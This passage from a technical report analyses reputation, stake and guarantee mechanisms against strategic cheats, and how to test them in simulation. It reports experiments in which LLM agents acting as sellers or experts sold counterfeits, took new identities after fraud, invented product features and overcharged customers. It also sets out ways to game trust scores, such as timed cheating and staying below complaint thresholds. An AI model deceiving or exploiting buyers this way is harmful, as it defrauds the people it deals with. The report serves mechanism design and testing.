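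AER is also weaker against a patient cheat than the proof suggests, because the proof covers only a con-man that cheats as soon as its trust reaches a chosen level. Suppose a provider does 100 good jobs first. Its trust is then so close to 1 that even a large multiple of the remaining gap is small. By the same formulas, it could cheat on the next ten jobs and still have a trust value of 0.92. AER is an improvement on the original model, which would let the provider cheat about 40 times before its trust fell below 0.8. But a provider that does all its good work first, like the worst attacker in Sirur and Muller's analysis, can still cheat many times in a row under AER.

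### What a clean record reveals about a strategic provider

Salehi-Abari and White don't try to identify a con-man before its first bad act, because a cooperative provider may always be tempted later. Early good behaviour is little help in identifying one. Suppose 90% of newcomers are honest and succeed on 95% of jobs, while the other 10% are strategic and do their first 20 jobs perfectly to earn trust. If a newcomer completes 20 jobs without a failure, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is strategic rises from 10% to 24%, because an honest provider would manage this only 36% of the time and a strategic one always would.

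The same 20 jobs would be excellent evidence that the provider isn't another kind of bad agent. A provider that cheats at random half the time has about one chance in a million of producing such a record. The record also shows that the provider is competent. But it can't show what the provider will do when cheating becomes profitable, because that hasn't happened yet.

A strategic provider may also lose nothing by starting honestly. In Kerr and Cohen's market, honest sales earn a profit, so a lag attacker makes money during its 45 honest days as well as its 15 days of cheating. Early good behaviour would be stronger evidence if the provider had to give something up, such as a chance to cheat that was as large as the next one.

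A truster can instead ask how much the provider would lose by cheating now. Suppose a seller expects 100 more orders of $10, makes $2.50 on each, and would lose them all if a buyer exposed it. Its reputation is worth $250. Cheating on an order saves the seller the cost of the goods, which is 75% of the price, so cheating pays on any order above about $333. That limit is lower if the seller can easily return under a new name. For larger orders, the truster needs protection other than the seller's reputation, however long and clean its record.

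## Deposits, guarantees and liability

A stake is money or another asset that a provider forfeits if it cheats. It can deter a cheat that no score has yet identified, even one that nobody knows anything about, because a single proven fraud is enough to trigger the loss. A bad score only reduces a provider's future business, so it does little to deter one that is about to leave or can return under a new name.

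The stake has to be large enough. A provider loses by cheating only if

chance of forfeiting the stake × stake > gain from cheating.

In the market with 25% margins described earlier, a seller that takes a $500 order and ships nothing saves $375. If the seller is certain to forfeit its stake, any stake above $375 removes that gain. If buyers can prove only half of such frauds, the stake has to be above $750.

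### Units of trust held against each sale

Basic Trunits, one of the five systems tested in that market, uses units of trust as the stake instead of money. Kerr's 2007 thesis, *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, gives the rule. A sale at price V locks up V/r of the seller's units, where the market operator chooses r. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets those units back plus a bonus equal to a fraction p of them. Otherwise, the seller loses them.

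With r at 5, a seller with 20 units can have up to $100 of unfinished sales. A $50 sale locks up 10 units. If p is 0.2 and the buyer is satisfied, the seller ends up with 22 units and can cover $110. If the buyer is dissatisfied, the seller has 10 units left and can cover $50. Small sales don't qualify a seller for large ones, since five honest $1 sales raise a seller's limit from $5 to just $6.

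The units are valuable because a seller needs them for future sales. A seller that cheats with its whole balance collects the full price once. An honest seller earns only its margin, but it can use the units again, along with the bonus. If its costs are a share c of the price, honesty pays better over h rounds of sales, counting the current one, when

(1 − c) × ((1 + p)^h − 1) / p > 1.

With costs of 75% and a bonus of 20%, this takes four rounds. Even a seller that plans to cheat at some point gains by waiting, because it can first earn one more margin honestly and still have all its units to cheat with. Kerr and Cohen (2007) use this argument in *Towards Provably Secure Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Marketplaces* to prove that a rational seller never cheats.

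The proof depends on assumptions that many markets don't meet. Sellers must act alone and always have another honest sale available, and buyers must report honestly. A seller that has run out of stock has no honest sale to wait for, so it gains by cheating.

Kerr and Cohen also assume that sellers can deliver whenever they choose to. If a tenth of an honest seller's sales fail by accident, each unit it locks up returns 0.9 × (1 + p) units on average. With a 20% bonus (p = 0.2) that is 1.08, and the seller's business can grow. With a 10% bonus it is 0.99, and its balance slowly shrinks. The bonus in effect compensates sellers for accidental failures, but a dishonest seller can use it for the steady cheating with surplus units described earlier.

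### Trust for sale, and cash deposits

A new seller has no units and can't earn any without making a sale. Free units for newcomers would reward re-entry, so Kerr proposes letting sellers buy and sell units.

This is safe only if a unit costs more than the value of the sales it covers. Suppose a unit covers $5 of sales. If it costs $4, a cheat can buy 10 units for $40, take a $50 payment without delivering anything, and gain $10. If it costs $6, the cheat spends $60 and loses $10. An honest seller with costs of 50% of sales and a 20% bonus would still buy at $6, because each unit brings in $9.10 of profit over three rounds of sales. This price also solves the exit problem, because a seller leaving the market makes more by selling its 10 units for $60 than by cheating for $50. But every honest sale creates new units, so the operator may have to stop the price from falling below $5. A newcomer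 also has to spend $60 before it can make a $50 sale, so a cash deposit would serve it just as well.

Kerr gives several reasons for preferring units to cash. If a forfeited deposit goes to the buyer, the buyer gains by complaining falsely, and if it goes to the operator, the operator gains by encouraging complaints. An unfair complaint also costs an honest seller money. Deposits also have to be large to deter cheating. If an item sells for $100 and costs the seller $60 to supply, a seller that cheats and forfeits a $50 deposit still keeps $50, which is more than the $40 an honest seller earns.

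Kerr expected high-volume sellers to find the capital requirement unworkable, but that depends on how easily they can borrow. A seller with sales of $1,000 a day, costs of 75% and a 14-day wait for reports must keep more than $10,500 on deposit. Borrowing that much at 10% a year costs about $2.90 a day, or just over 1% of the seller's $250 daily profit. But a newcomer that can't raise the deposit can't trade at that volume.

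### Guarantees on individual claims

A seller can also stake money on a specific claim about a product. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market in which language models do all the buying and selling. A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes the prices, and buyers discover the quality only after paying.

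A seller can guarantee a claim of high quality by staking $8 on it. The buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and receives the stake if the claim was false.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality product, honest claim | $4 | $4 |
| Low-quality product, honest claim | $1 | $1 |
| Low-quality product, false claim, no challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low-quality product, false guaranteed claim, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

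If buyers successfully challenge a share q of false guaranteed claims, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8q dollars per sale, which is less than the honest profit of $4 when q is above one quarter. In general, honesty is more profitable when q exceeds the seller's saving from making the worse product divided by the stake, which here is 2/8.

That threshold applies to each unit sold, but a seller can spend only $18 a round on production. It can make four high-quality units and earn $16 honestly, or make nine low-quality units and sell them all as high-quality. If the stakes don't count against this budget, cheating on all nine earns 9 × (6 − 8q), which is less than $16 only when q is above 53%. A stake large enough to deter cheating on a single sale may therefore be too small if cheating also lets the seller make more sales.

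A cheat can also make false claims without a guarantee and keep the full $6. The guarantee works only if buyers reject claims of high quality that don't carry one. If they do, and they challenge every false claim, honest sellers have a reason to offer guarantees and dishonest ones can't afford to.

### What sellers planned and what they did

Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times. Each run had ten sellers, ten buyers and ten rounds, and GPT-4o played every role. In the market with reputation alone, they also interviewed each seller in every round about hypothetical situations and left the answers out of the seller's memory.

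All the sellers said they would switch to low quality if this were the last round and the market were about to delete their reputation. In 63% of the answers about re-entry, sellers chose to take a new identity. The figures were 43% for exploiting buyers at the start, when sellers have no record, and 16% for exploiting them during the delay before ratings appear.

These answers show what the model chose when a question described an opportunity and offered two options. In the question about re-entry, for example, the seller had already ruined its reputation through fraud. Sellers' actual behaviour in the market was milder. They re-entered 10.6 times per run, about once per seller, and 26% of the units they listed were counterfeits, meaning low-quality products advertised as high-quality. In the separate comparison with guarantees, 13% of the units sold in the market with reputation alone were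 counterfeits (45.8 of 357).

The sellers also did not all cheat as much as they could in the last round. From the second round on, the market averaged only 10 to 13 low-quality units per round, including those that sellers described honestly. If all ten sellers had cheated as much as their budgets allowed in the last round, there would have been 90.

Adding guarantees made a large difference.

| Average per run | Reputation alone | Reputation and guarantees |
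|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality units sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Buyers' gains nearly doubled, mostly because sellers made more high-quality products. The extra genuine units account for $594 of the $709 increase, and the drop in counterfeits accounts for $127.

With guarantees, sellers' total profit is also exactly what they would have earned if all 14 counterfeits had brought in the full $6 and no seller had lost a stake. Unless the totals leave out forfeited stakes, those counterfeits either carried no guarantee or went unchallenged. The sellers' instructions described the penalty in detail, so the threat alone may have changed their behaviour.

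Reputation could have little effect in this experiment because buyers had far more money than they needed and bought every unit on sale. A seller with terrible ratings therefore sold as much as one with perfect ratings. The results show that guarantees can help when bad ratings don't reduce a seller's sales, but not how much guarantees would add in a market where buyers avoid badly rated sellers.

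Lei and colleagues then pressured the sellers by posting a message in a channel where they could talk to one another. Guarantees cut counterfeits from 7.4 to zero per run when the message was about higher platform fees, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when it was about an urgent loan payment. When the message announced a price war, the number fell only from 9.8 to 8.0, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The price war existed only in the message. The platform still fixed prices and the payoffs were unchanged, so GPT-4o's response to a stake depended on more than the sums involved. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so a market using current models would need new tests.

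### Liability and verifiable work

Some services are harder to judge than products. A customer may know that a repair worked but not whether a cheaper one would have worked too. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets for such services, with GPT-5.1 as both the experts and their customers.

Four experts compete for four customers, each of whom has a big or a small problem with equal probability. A solution is worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only small problems. Experts post a price for each treatment and diagnose every problem correctly, so they can cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much or charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

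Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. The first places no restrictions on experts. Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the matching price. Under liability, the expert has to solve the customer's problem. They also varied the experts' instructions. Some experts were given no objective, while others were told to maximise their own income, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint income of expert and customer.

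In 50 single-round markets per condition, customers facing unrestricted experts almost always stayed away unless the experts were maximising joint income. Under liability, every customer took part, whatever the experts' objective. But experts with no objective or a selfish one still overcharged when they could, and both groups posted an average price of 8 for either treatment. A customer whose problem was solved then ended up with 2, only slightly more than it would have had by staying out.

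The simulation enforces liability perfectly, because an expert who is liable to a customer can't choose an inadequate treatment. In a real market, someone would need to establish that the work was inadequate, find the provider's owner and collect the money. Liability doesn't require anyone to lock up capital in advance, but it can't deter an owner who can't be traced or can't pay.

In this part of their study, Erlei and Meub tested reputation without liability, using 15 markets per condition, each lasting 16 rounds. Their "reputation" is what this report calls direct trust, because customers could recognise experts they had used before but couldn't share their experience. The table shows efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved beyond what customers would have had by staying out. The figures for people come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck,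 Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same rules.

| Experts | Neither | Recognisable experts | Verifiable treatment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 14% | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 47% | 78% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, own income | 50% | 19% | 20% | 35% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 89% | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| GPT-5.1, joint income | 87% | 85% | 95% | 84% |

Being able to recognise experts raised customers' income when the experts had no objective, but lowered it when they were selfish. Experts with no objective undertreated 87% of big problems when customers could recognise them, compared with nearly 100% when they couldn't, and customers' total income rose from 103 to 184 per market. Selfish experts undertreated every big problem whether or not customers could recognise them, and customers' income fell from 160 to 55, well below the 102 they would have earned by staying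 out of the market.

Customers chose experts mainly by price and kept returning even when they were losing money. If all four experts cheat, being able to recognise them doesn't help a customer find an honest one. Verifiability raised efficiency among people but lowered it when the experts were GPT-5.1 with no objective or a selfish objective, unless customers could also recognise the selfish experts.

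The experts' objective had a much larger effect than any of these rules. Experts told to care about fairness or joint income undertreated at most 13% of big problems. But when their treatment wasn't verifiable, those maximising joint income lost money on average. Few owners would therefore want to give their agents that instruction.

### Penalties when nobody can check the truth

A guarantee needs someone to decide whether a claim was true. Many platforms can't do this and see only complaints, some of them mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for such platforms and tested it on four models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

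The models acted as merchants writing listings for products from real catalogues. Each merchant saw only some of a product's true features and could either leave the others out or invent them. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of listings contained invented features even when the models were told to be honest. When the same models acted as buyers, they preferred a listing with one invented feature to the honest version at least 80% of the time.

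In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The penalty therefore ignores complaint rates up to 7.5%:

drop in reputation = c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075),

where c sets the overall strength and r is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1. At a complaint rate of 6% there is no penalty. At 12%, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 0.21c and one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.13c. Trusted merchants pay more because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine their claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

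Yang and colleagues simulated 30 competing merchants over five rounds and repeated this with 30 different markets. Honest merchants kept all their sales under the new penalty, 96% under the beta score and 91% under a flat penalty on all complaints. For all four models, the new penalty also gave the lowest total of buyers' losses and honest merchants' lost sales. This was partly because they based the 7.5% allowance on the rate of mistaken complaints built into the simulation.

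The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing liars' sales, and on its own it barely changed how much the merchants lied. They became more honest only when they received a note after a fall in reputation telling them to reconsider whatever might have caused it. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, the share of added features that were invented fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma and 62 for Llama, the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect. Explaining the penalty in the instructions every round worked less well, leaving the share near 50%.

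A platform that doesn't control its merchants' agents can't be sure they will act on such a note, so it should count on the penalty to limit liars' sales but not to make them honest.

A calculating liar can also avoid the penalty by staying just below the allowance, because the platform can't tell complaints about lies from mistaken ones. If misled buyers complain 30% of the time, the liar can invent a tenth of the features it adds. If they complain 10% of the time, it can invent half, and at 7.5% it can invent them all.

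Unreliable complaints would weaken a cash guarantee too. Suppose the $8 stake in TruthMarketTwin went to any buyer who complained. If a share d of deceived buyers and a share f of satisfied buyers complain, a cheating seller earns 6 − 8d per sale and an honest seller earns 4 − 8f. Honesty is more profitable only if d is more than 25 percentage points above f. If 5% of satisfied buyers complained, more than 30% of deceived buyers would have to complain to make honesty more profitable, and honest sellers would lose a tenth of their profit.

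### When stakes are too expensive

High-risk jobs need large stakes, which many honest agents can't afford. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing markets of AI agents, calculates the value of cheating that a stake can deter by multiplying the stake by the chance of detection and the share forfeited. For high-risk jobs, even a reduced minimum stake comes to about $324,000, and locking it up costs about $89 a day. *AgentCity* acknowledges that only agents with cheap capital could rationally take such jobs. The stakes in its prototype deter only about $0.10 worth of cheating.

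Under the proposal, small agents could pool their money into a shared stake. This lets newcomers join, but it also spreads the loss. If ten agents share an $8 stake equally, a member that cheats loses only 80 cents of its own money, less than the $2 it gains by cheating. The pool would have to recover the rest from the cheat or choose its members carefully, which brings back the problem of screening.

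A larger stake can make cheating more attractive if capital is expensive enough. In the model from *Tempting the Agent* (2026), this happens when a > 1 − β, where a is the cost per period of locking up one dollar and β is the value today of a dollar received next period. Suppose β is 0.95 and a is 0.06. An agent that stays honest indefinitely gives up $6 per period on a $100 stake, which is worth $120 today (6/0.05), while forfeiting the stake costs only $100. An operator can reduce this problem by paying interest on stakes.

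### False challenges and honest mistakes

Guarantees also give buyers a reason to cheat. In TruthMarketTwin, a false challenge always fails and costs the buyer a $1 fee. A real arbitrator would sometimes uphold false challenges. If it upheld a share e of them, a dishonest buyer would gain an average of 8e − 1 dollars per false challenge, so lying would be profitable if e were above one in eight. Raising the fee to $3 would raise that threshold to three in eight, but it would also give honest buyers less reason to challenge false claims about cheap products.

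Paying the stake to someone else would remove the dishonest buyer's gain, but honest buyers would have no financial reason to pay for a challenge. Basic Trunits pays buyers nothing for a complaint, but a competitor posing as a buyer could still destroy a seller's units with false complaints.

A stake also doesn't make an incompetent provider competent. Suppose a seller pays the full cost of high quality but produces low-quality products 30% of the time. If buyers successfully challenge every failure, it still earns 4 − 8 × 0.3, or $1.60 per sale on average, so it stays in business. It loses money only if it fails more than half the time, and it will decline the work in advance only if it knows its own failure rate. Language models judge their own competence poorly, so many would accept jobs they can't do and forfeit the stake.

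In that case, the guarantee still compensates the buyer, but only up to the amount staked, so the buyer also needs the exposure limits described earlier.

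## Testing a reputation mechanism in simulation

A reputation mechanism that stops one kind of bad agent may be vulnerable to another, so its operator should attack it in simulation before real cheats can. Published tests are seldom enough. Schlosser, Voss and Brückner noted in *On the Simulation of Global Reputation Systems* (2006) that most papers proposing a new system compare it with only one other system or with none. Mogoş and Schieferdecker add that researchers have no generally accepted method for evaluating trust models.

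### A test procedure

The steps below are in order, mainly so that the tester can't pick a flattering measure after seeing the results.

1. Choose the harm to limit and write it down before the first run. A market operator might choose the total amount that buyers lose in the first year, on condition that the mechanism rejects no more than 5% of good providers.
2. Run three baselines in the same market: trusters that choose at random, trusters that use only direct trust, and a perfectly informed chooser that knows each provider's success rate and whether it means to cheat on this order.
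3. Add incompetent providers, then providers that cheat at random, then strategic ones. Give each kind its own runs before mixing them.
4. Vary the share of bad providers, the turnover, the reputation lag, the size of the largest orders and the cost of a new identity.
5. Show the rules to someone who had no part in the design and ask that person to beat them.

The baselines make a raw loss easier to interpret. Suppose buyers lose $10,000 when they choose at random and still lose $1,000 with perfect information, because even good providers sometimes fail. If they lose $3,000 under the mechanism, it has removed 78% of the avoidable harm (7,000/9,000). But if direct trust alone cuts the loss to $3,500, pooling reports has added less than 6 percentage points.

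*A Platform for the Evaluation of Distributed Reputation Algorithms* (Agate, De Paola and colleagues, 2018) uses another baseline, the truth-holder, which applies the mechanism's own formula to the true result of every job instead of to what agents report. If the mechanism's scores are wrong, the error comes from the reports when the truth-holder's scores are accurate, and from the formula when they are wrong too.

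Step 4 can take a lot of computing. Five settings with three values each give 243 combinations. Changing one setting at a time requires only 11, but it misses the harm that settings cause mainly in combination. For example, a long reputation lag is much more harmful when identities are free, because a cheat can start again under a new identity as soon as buyers catch it.

Each combination also needs repeated runs, because one market may happen to have better providers than another. In *An Evaluation Framework for Reputation Management Systems*, West, Kannan and colleagues reduce this noise by writing out the whole sequence of requests in advance and replaying it for every mechanism. Suppose the losses under each of two mechanisms have a standard deviation of $500 between runs. If each mechanism runs in separate random markets, the difference in losses has a standard deviation of about $700.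 If both replay the same requests and their losses have a correlation of 0.9, that falls to about $220, and the comparison needs only a tenth as many runs.

### What four testbeds can test

Researchers have built several ready-made simulators. All of them leave out something that an operator may need.

ART, the painting-appraisal market described earlier, is a competition that ranks complete agents by their earnings. Agate and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how accurate an agent's estimates are or whether a mechanism discourages bad behaviour. An agent's earnings alone don't show whether it won by judging others well or by spending shrewdly.

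*TREET* describes a testbed that Kerr and Cohen developed from the market in which they had tested strategic sellers. The testbed covers reputation lag, value imbalance and flooding with accounts, but only in marketplaces. Agents can join and leave at random, but the tester can't schedule when they do, so it would be hard to simulate 50 cheats arriving together on a particular day.

West and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built a simulator of a file-sharing network. Who requests which file is fixed in advance, and the reputation mechanism affects only who supplies it. Bad agents act according to fixed probabilities that don't depend on the client or the file, so they can't save their cheating for a valuable request. The simulator models Sybil attackers even more simply, recording no feedback from or about them. West and colleagues conclude that reputation systems are highly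 effective even against colluding groups, but that conclusion doesn't extend to agents that choose when to cheat.

DRESS comes from a group at the University of Palermo that has built a series of general simulators. An early paper by Agate, De Paola and colleagues, *Vulnerability Evaluation of Distributed Reputation Management Systems*, proposes three measures of weakness. Time to compromise is how long false reports take to push a score past the halfway mark in the wrong direction. Collusion complexity is the share of agents that must lie to do this within 250 time steps. Exploitation time, a form of detection delay, is how long a provider can misbehave before its score falls below halfway.

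| Testbed | Well suited to testing | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Complete buying strategies, judged by profit | Accuracy of scores, attacks on the scoring system |
| TREET | Reputation lag, value imbalance and flooding in a marketplace | Scheduled arrivals, settings other than marketplaces |
| DRESS and related simulators | False praise, false accusations, on-and-off cheating and Sybil attacks | Financial losses, since the built-in measures count services |
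| Pennsylvania trace simulator | Different formulas on identical requests | Order sizes, cheats that choose when to act |

One of the Palermo tests shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *A Simulation Software for the Evaluation of Vulnerabilities in Reputation Management Systems*, Agate, De Paola and colleagues (2021) compared the beta system with Core, a system for wireless networks, using 100 agents over 500 time steps. They rated how vulnerable each system was to each attack from 0 to 10. The beta system scored 4.5 for false accusations and 4.6 for false praise, while Core scored 0 for both. Core passes on only favourable reports, so false accusations hardly spread. It also gives the most weight to old outcomes.

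That emphasis on old outcomes gives Core almost no protection against a provider that changes its behaviour. In the Core setup, the newest outcome has a weight of zero, and one from ten steps earlier has a weight of 0.65. Core's rating for on-and-off cheating was 9.95, compared with 4.1 for the beta system. A provider that started well could then misbehave for 99% of each cycle without its Core score falling below the alarm level. Under the beta system, with a forgetting factor of 0.9, the limit was about 17%. Core looked nearly perfect in tests with lying witnesses, so those tests alone would not have revealed this weakness.

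False praise distorted Core's scores, and the distortion grew with the number of liars. None of it counted as a successful attack, because an attack succeeds only if it pushes a score past halfway. Agate and colleagues ran these tests to demonstrate the software, not to determine which system is better.

### Scoring rules under hostile agents

In one of the broader comparisons, Schlosser and colleagues tested 17 scoring rules in a simulated community whose members trade in pairs and rate each other. They dropped one rule because even honest agents couldn't earn a good score under it. Members prefer partners with good reputations and expect a partner to have a better reputation when the deal is larger. Complete cheating earns three times as much as honest dealing.

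The community contained honest members and four hostile types:

- **Build-and-cheat agents** behave honestly until others trust them, misbehave until their reputation collapses, then start over.
- **Colluders** always praise one another and give outsiders neutral service.
- **False accusers** give good, neutral or bad service at random and rate everyone badly.
- **Free riders** refuse all requests from others and never rate anyone.

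The table shows the share of each type at which a rule stopped giving dependable scores. The tests went up to 80%.

| Scoring rule | Build-and-cheat | Colluders | False accusers | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ratings, as on eBay | No protection | 50% | 60% | Withstood 80% |
| Average rating | No protection | 60% | 70% | Withstood 80% |
| Beta | No protection | 50% | 70% | Withstood 80% |
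| EigenTrust | No protection | Withstood 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Sporas | No protection | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| Yu and Singh | No protection | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Latest rating only | Withstood 80% | Withstood 80% | 50% | Withstood 80% |

The rule that counts only the latest rating, and a variant that also weights ratings by the value of the deal, were the only original rules to withstand build-and-cheat agents. Under the latest-rating rule, one bad act wipes out a provider's good reputation, however long its record. But one false accusation does the same to an honest provider, which then struggles to find a partner that could give it a good rating. EigenTrust failed with relatively few free riders because it needs many ratings to work out who trusts whom.

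Schlosser and colleagues then designed a compromise called BlurredSquared. Each rating is −1, 0 or 1, and the score is

latest rating + previous rating/2² + the one before/3² + …

All the older ratings together have a weight of at most 0.645, so a single new bad rating always makes the score negative. An earlier rule in the comparison divided older ratings by 2, 3 and so on without squaring. Under that rule, a provider with 100 good ratings could cheat seven times in a row before the eighth made its score negative, and one with 1,000 good ratings could cheat 23 times. BlurredSquared withstood an 80% share of any hostile type except false accusers, for which its limit was 60%.

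These limits depend on how members use the scores. Schlosser and colleagues had to choose what score counts as fully trustworthy under each rule, such as 0.8 for beta and 120 for the eBay sum. They suspect that their model of this decision explains Sporas's poor results. Mogoş and Schieferdecker point out that the framework also can't represent direct experience, so a member that has just lost money to a cheat sees the same score as everyone else.

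### Why a good result can be misleading

Schlosser and colleagues designed BlurredSquared after seeing how the other rules had failed, then tested it against the same agents. A cheat that knew the formula would behave differently from those agents. After a long good record and one bad act, its score is −0.36, but one good act raises it to 1.14, out of a maximum of 1.64. A provider that cheats on every second job has a score of about 0.82, half the maximum, just before it cheats each time. Whether anyone would deal with it at that score depends on how cautious they are. The build-and-cheat agents in the simulation never alternated in this way, because they kept misbehaving until their reputation was ruined.

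Designers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they wrote the rules. Salehi-Abari and White argue that real adversaries concentrate on exploiting the trust model itself, so researchers should measure how well it resists exploitation. A tester can imitate an adaptive attacker by searching for the most profitable version of each attack. The Palermo simulators do this in a limited way, by rerunning on-and-off cheating with different shares of bad behaviour to find the largest share that keeps the score above the alarm level. Attackers can also watch their own estimated score and change their behaviour when it crosses a chosen limit. An operator could extend the search to order size, timing and the number of accounts, with profit as the target.

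A mechanism that survives every attack in a test may still be unsafe, as Kerr and Cohen warned about their own tests. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks drawn at random from all the possible versions, and none succeeds. Up to 3% of the versions could still work, because a test of that size would have about a 5% chance of missing them all. That small share is reassuring only if attackers also choose at random, and a determined cheat will look for the versions that work and use only those.

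Averages from late in a run, like those Kerr and Cohen reported, are misleading in another way because they leave out buyers' early losses. The following invented numbers show how this omission can reverse a ranking of mechanisms. Each mechanism guides 4,000 purchases, and a wrong choice costs $10.

| Invented example | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices, purchases 1–1,000 | 300 | 100 |
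| Wrong choices, purchases 1,001–2,000 | 120 | 80 |
| Wrong choices, purchases 2,001–3,000 | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong choices, purchases 3,001–4,000 | 20 | 60 |
| Accuracy over the last 1,000 purchases | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy over the second half | 97% | 94% |
| Total loss | $4,800 | $3,000 |

Mechanism A is more accurate at the end, but buyers lose 60% more under it. If both mechanisms kept their final error rates, A would need another 4,500 purchases to catch up. In a market with high turnover, it might never catch up, because new providers would keep sending it back to the early stage.

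The size of the orders could reverse the ranking again. If only four of B's 300 wrong choices were on $1,000 orders and each lost the full amount, B's total loss would be $6,960, and A would be the better choice.

### Screening and learning in the same market

FIRE's test of references, described earlier, measures how much screening adds to learning from outcomes, because trusters learned from outcomes whether or not they had references. It doesn't show how well screening would work alone, so it doesn't quite compare the two methods.

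A full comparison of screening and learning takes four runs: one with neither method, one with each alone and one with both. For a simple case, the results can be calculated from the methods described earlier. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive. Ten of them succeed on half of their jobs, and the other 90 succeed on 90%. Each does 100 jobs unless it is stopped. Screening gives every newcomer nine test tasks and rejects it at the third failure. Learning uses the sequential test with both error rates set at 5%. Extra failures are those beyond the number that good providers would have caused on the same jobs.

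| Method | Extra failures, immediate results | Extra failures, results 70 jobs late | Good newcomers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Screening only | 36 | 36 | 5 |
| Learning only | 37 | 309 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 28 | 7 |

When results arrive immediately, screening and learning from outcomes prevent about the same amount of harm, but screening also uses 900 test tasks and rejects more good newcomers. Adding screening to learning prevents about 34 failures, or one for every 27 test tasks, so it is worthwhile only if a failure is far worse than the loss of a test task. When results arrive 70 jobs late, adding the same 900 test tasks prevents about 281 failures, or one for roughly every three tasks.

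The calculation assumes that bad newcomers treat tests like real work, which favours screening. If five of the ten bad newcomers recognised the tests and passed them as often as good providers do, screening alone would leave about 207 extra failures. The result for learning would not change as long as those five kept failing at the same steady rate. An operator should run the comparison with its own reputation lag and with some providers that can recognise a test.

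### Checking the simulation against a real market

A simulated market may still behave differently from the market it represents. The eBay seller histories in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) offer a useful check on simulated results. A seller's weekly sales growth rate fell from 5% to −8% after its first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first but had much less effect.

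Sales that fall 8% a week take about eight weeks to halve. If the decline continued, the seller would still make 11 or 12 normal weeks' worth of sales before its business disappeared. Simulated buyers often react much faster. If they always pick the highest scorer, as in Kerr and Cohen's market, a seller can lose all its sales of a product when one complaint drops its score slightly below a rival's. A simulation with that rule probably underestimates the detection delay in a market like eBay.

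The beta score also doesn't capture the difference between how buyers respond to a first complaint and to later ones. For a seller with 50 good ratings, it falls from 0.98 to 0.96 after one negative rating and to 0.94 after a second, so both count about equally. An operator with sales records can adjust the simulated buyers until they respond as real ones do, then rerun the attacks.

How often buyers report matters just as much. Most simulations assume that every buyer reports every outcome, but nearly all the ratings in the AI-agent registries described earlier had no evidence that a job took place. If only one buyer in ten leaves a genuine report, it will take about 65 sales to collect the 6.5 reports needed to identify a provider that fails half its jobs.

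Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than they did on average over their lifetime. The exit problem predicts this, but a seller running out of money might also ship late and get complaints before it closes, without meaning to cheat anyone.

Feedback alone can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show what the seller intended. In a simulation, the tester decides what each seller intends and can run the two cases separately. Sellers that plan their exit should get complaints mainly about large orders, while those whose business is failing should get complaints about orders of every size. An operator that records the value of each order could then look for either pattern among the sellers that have left its market.
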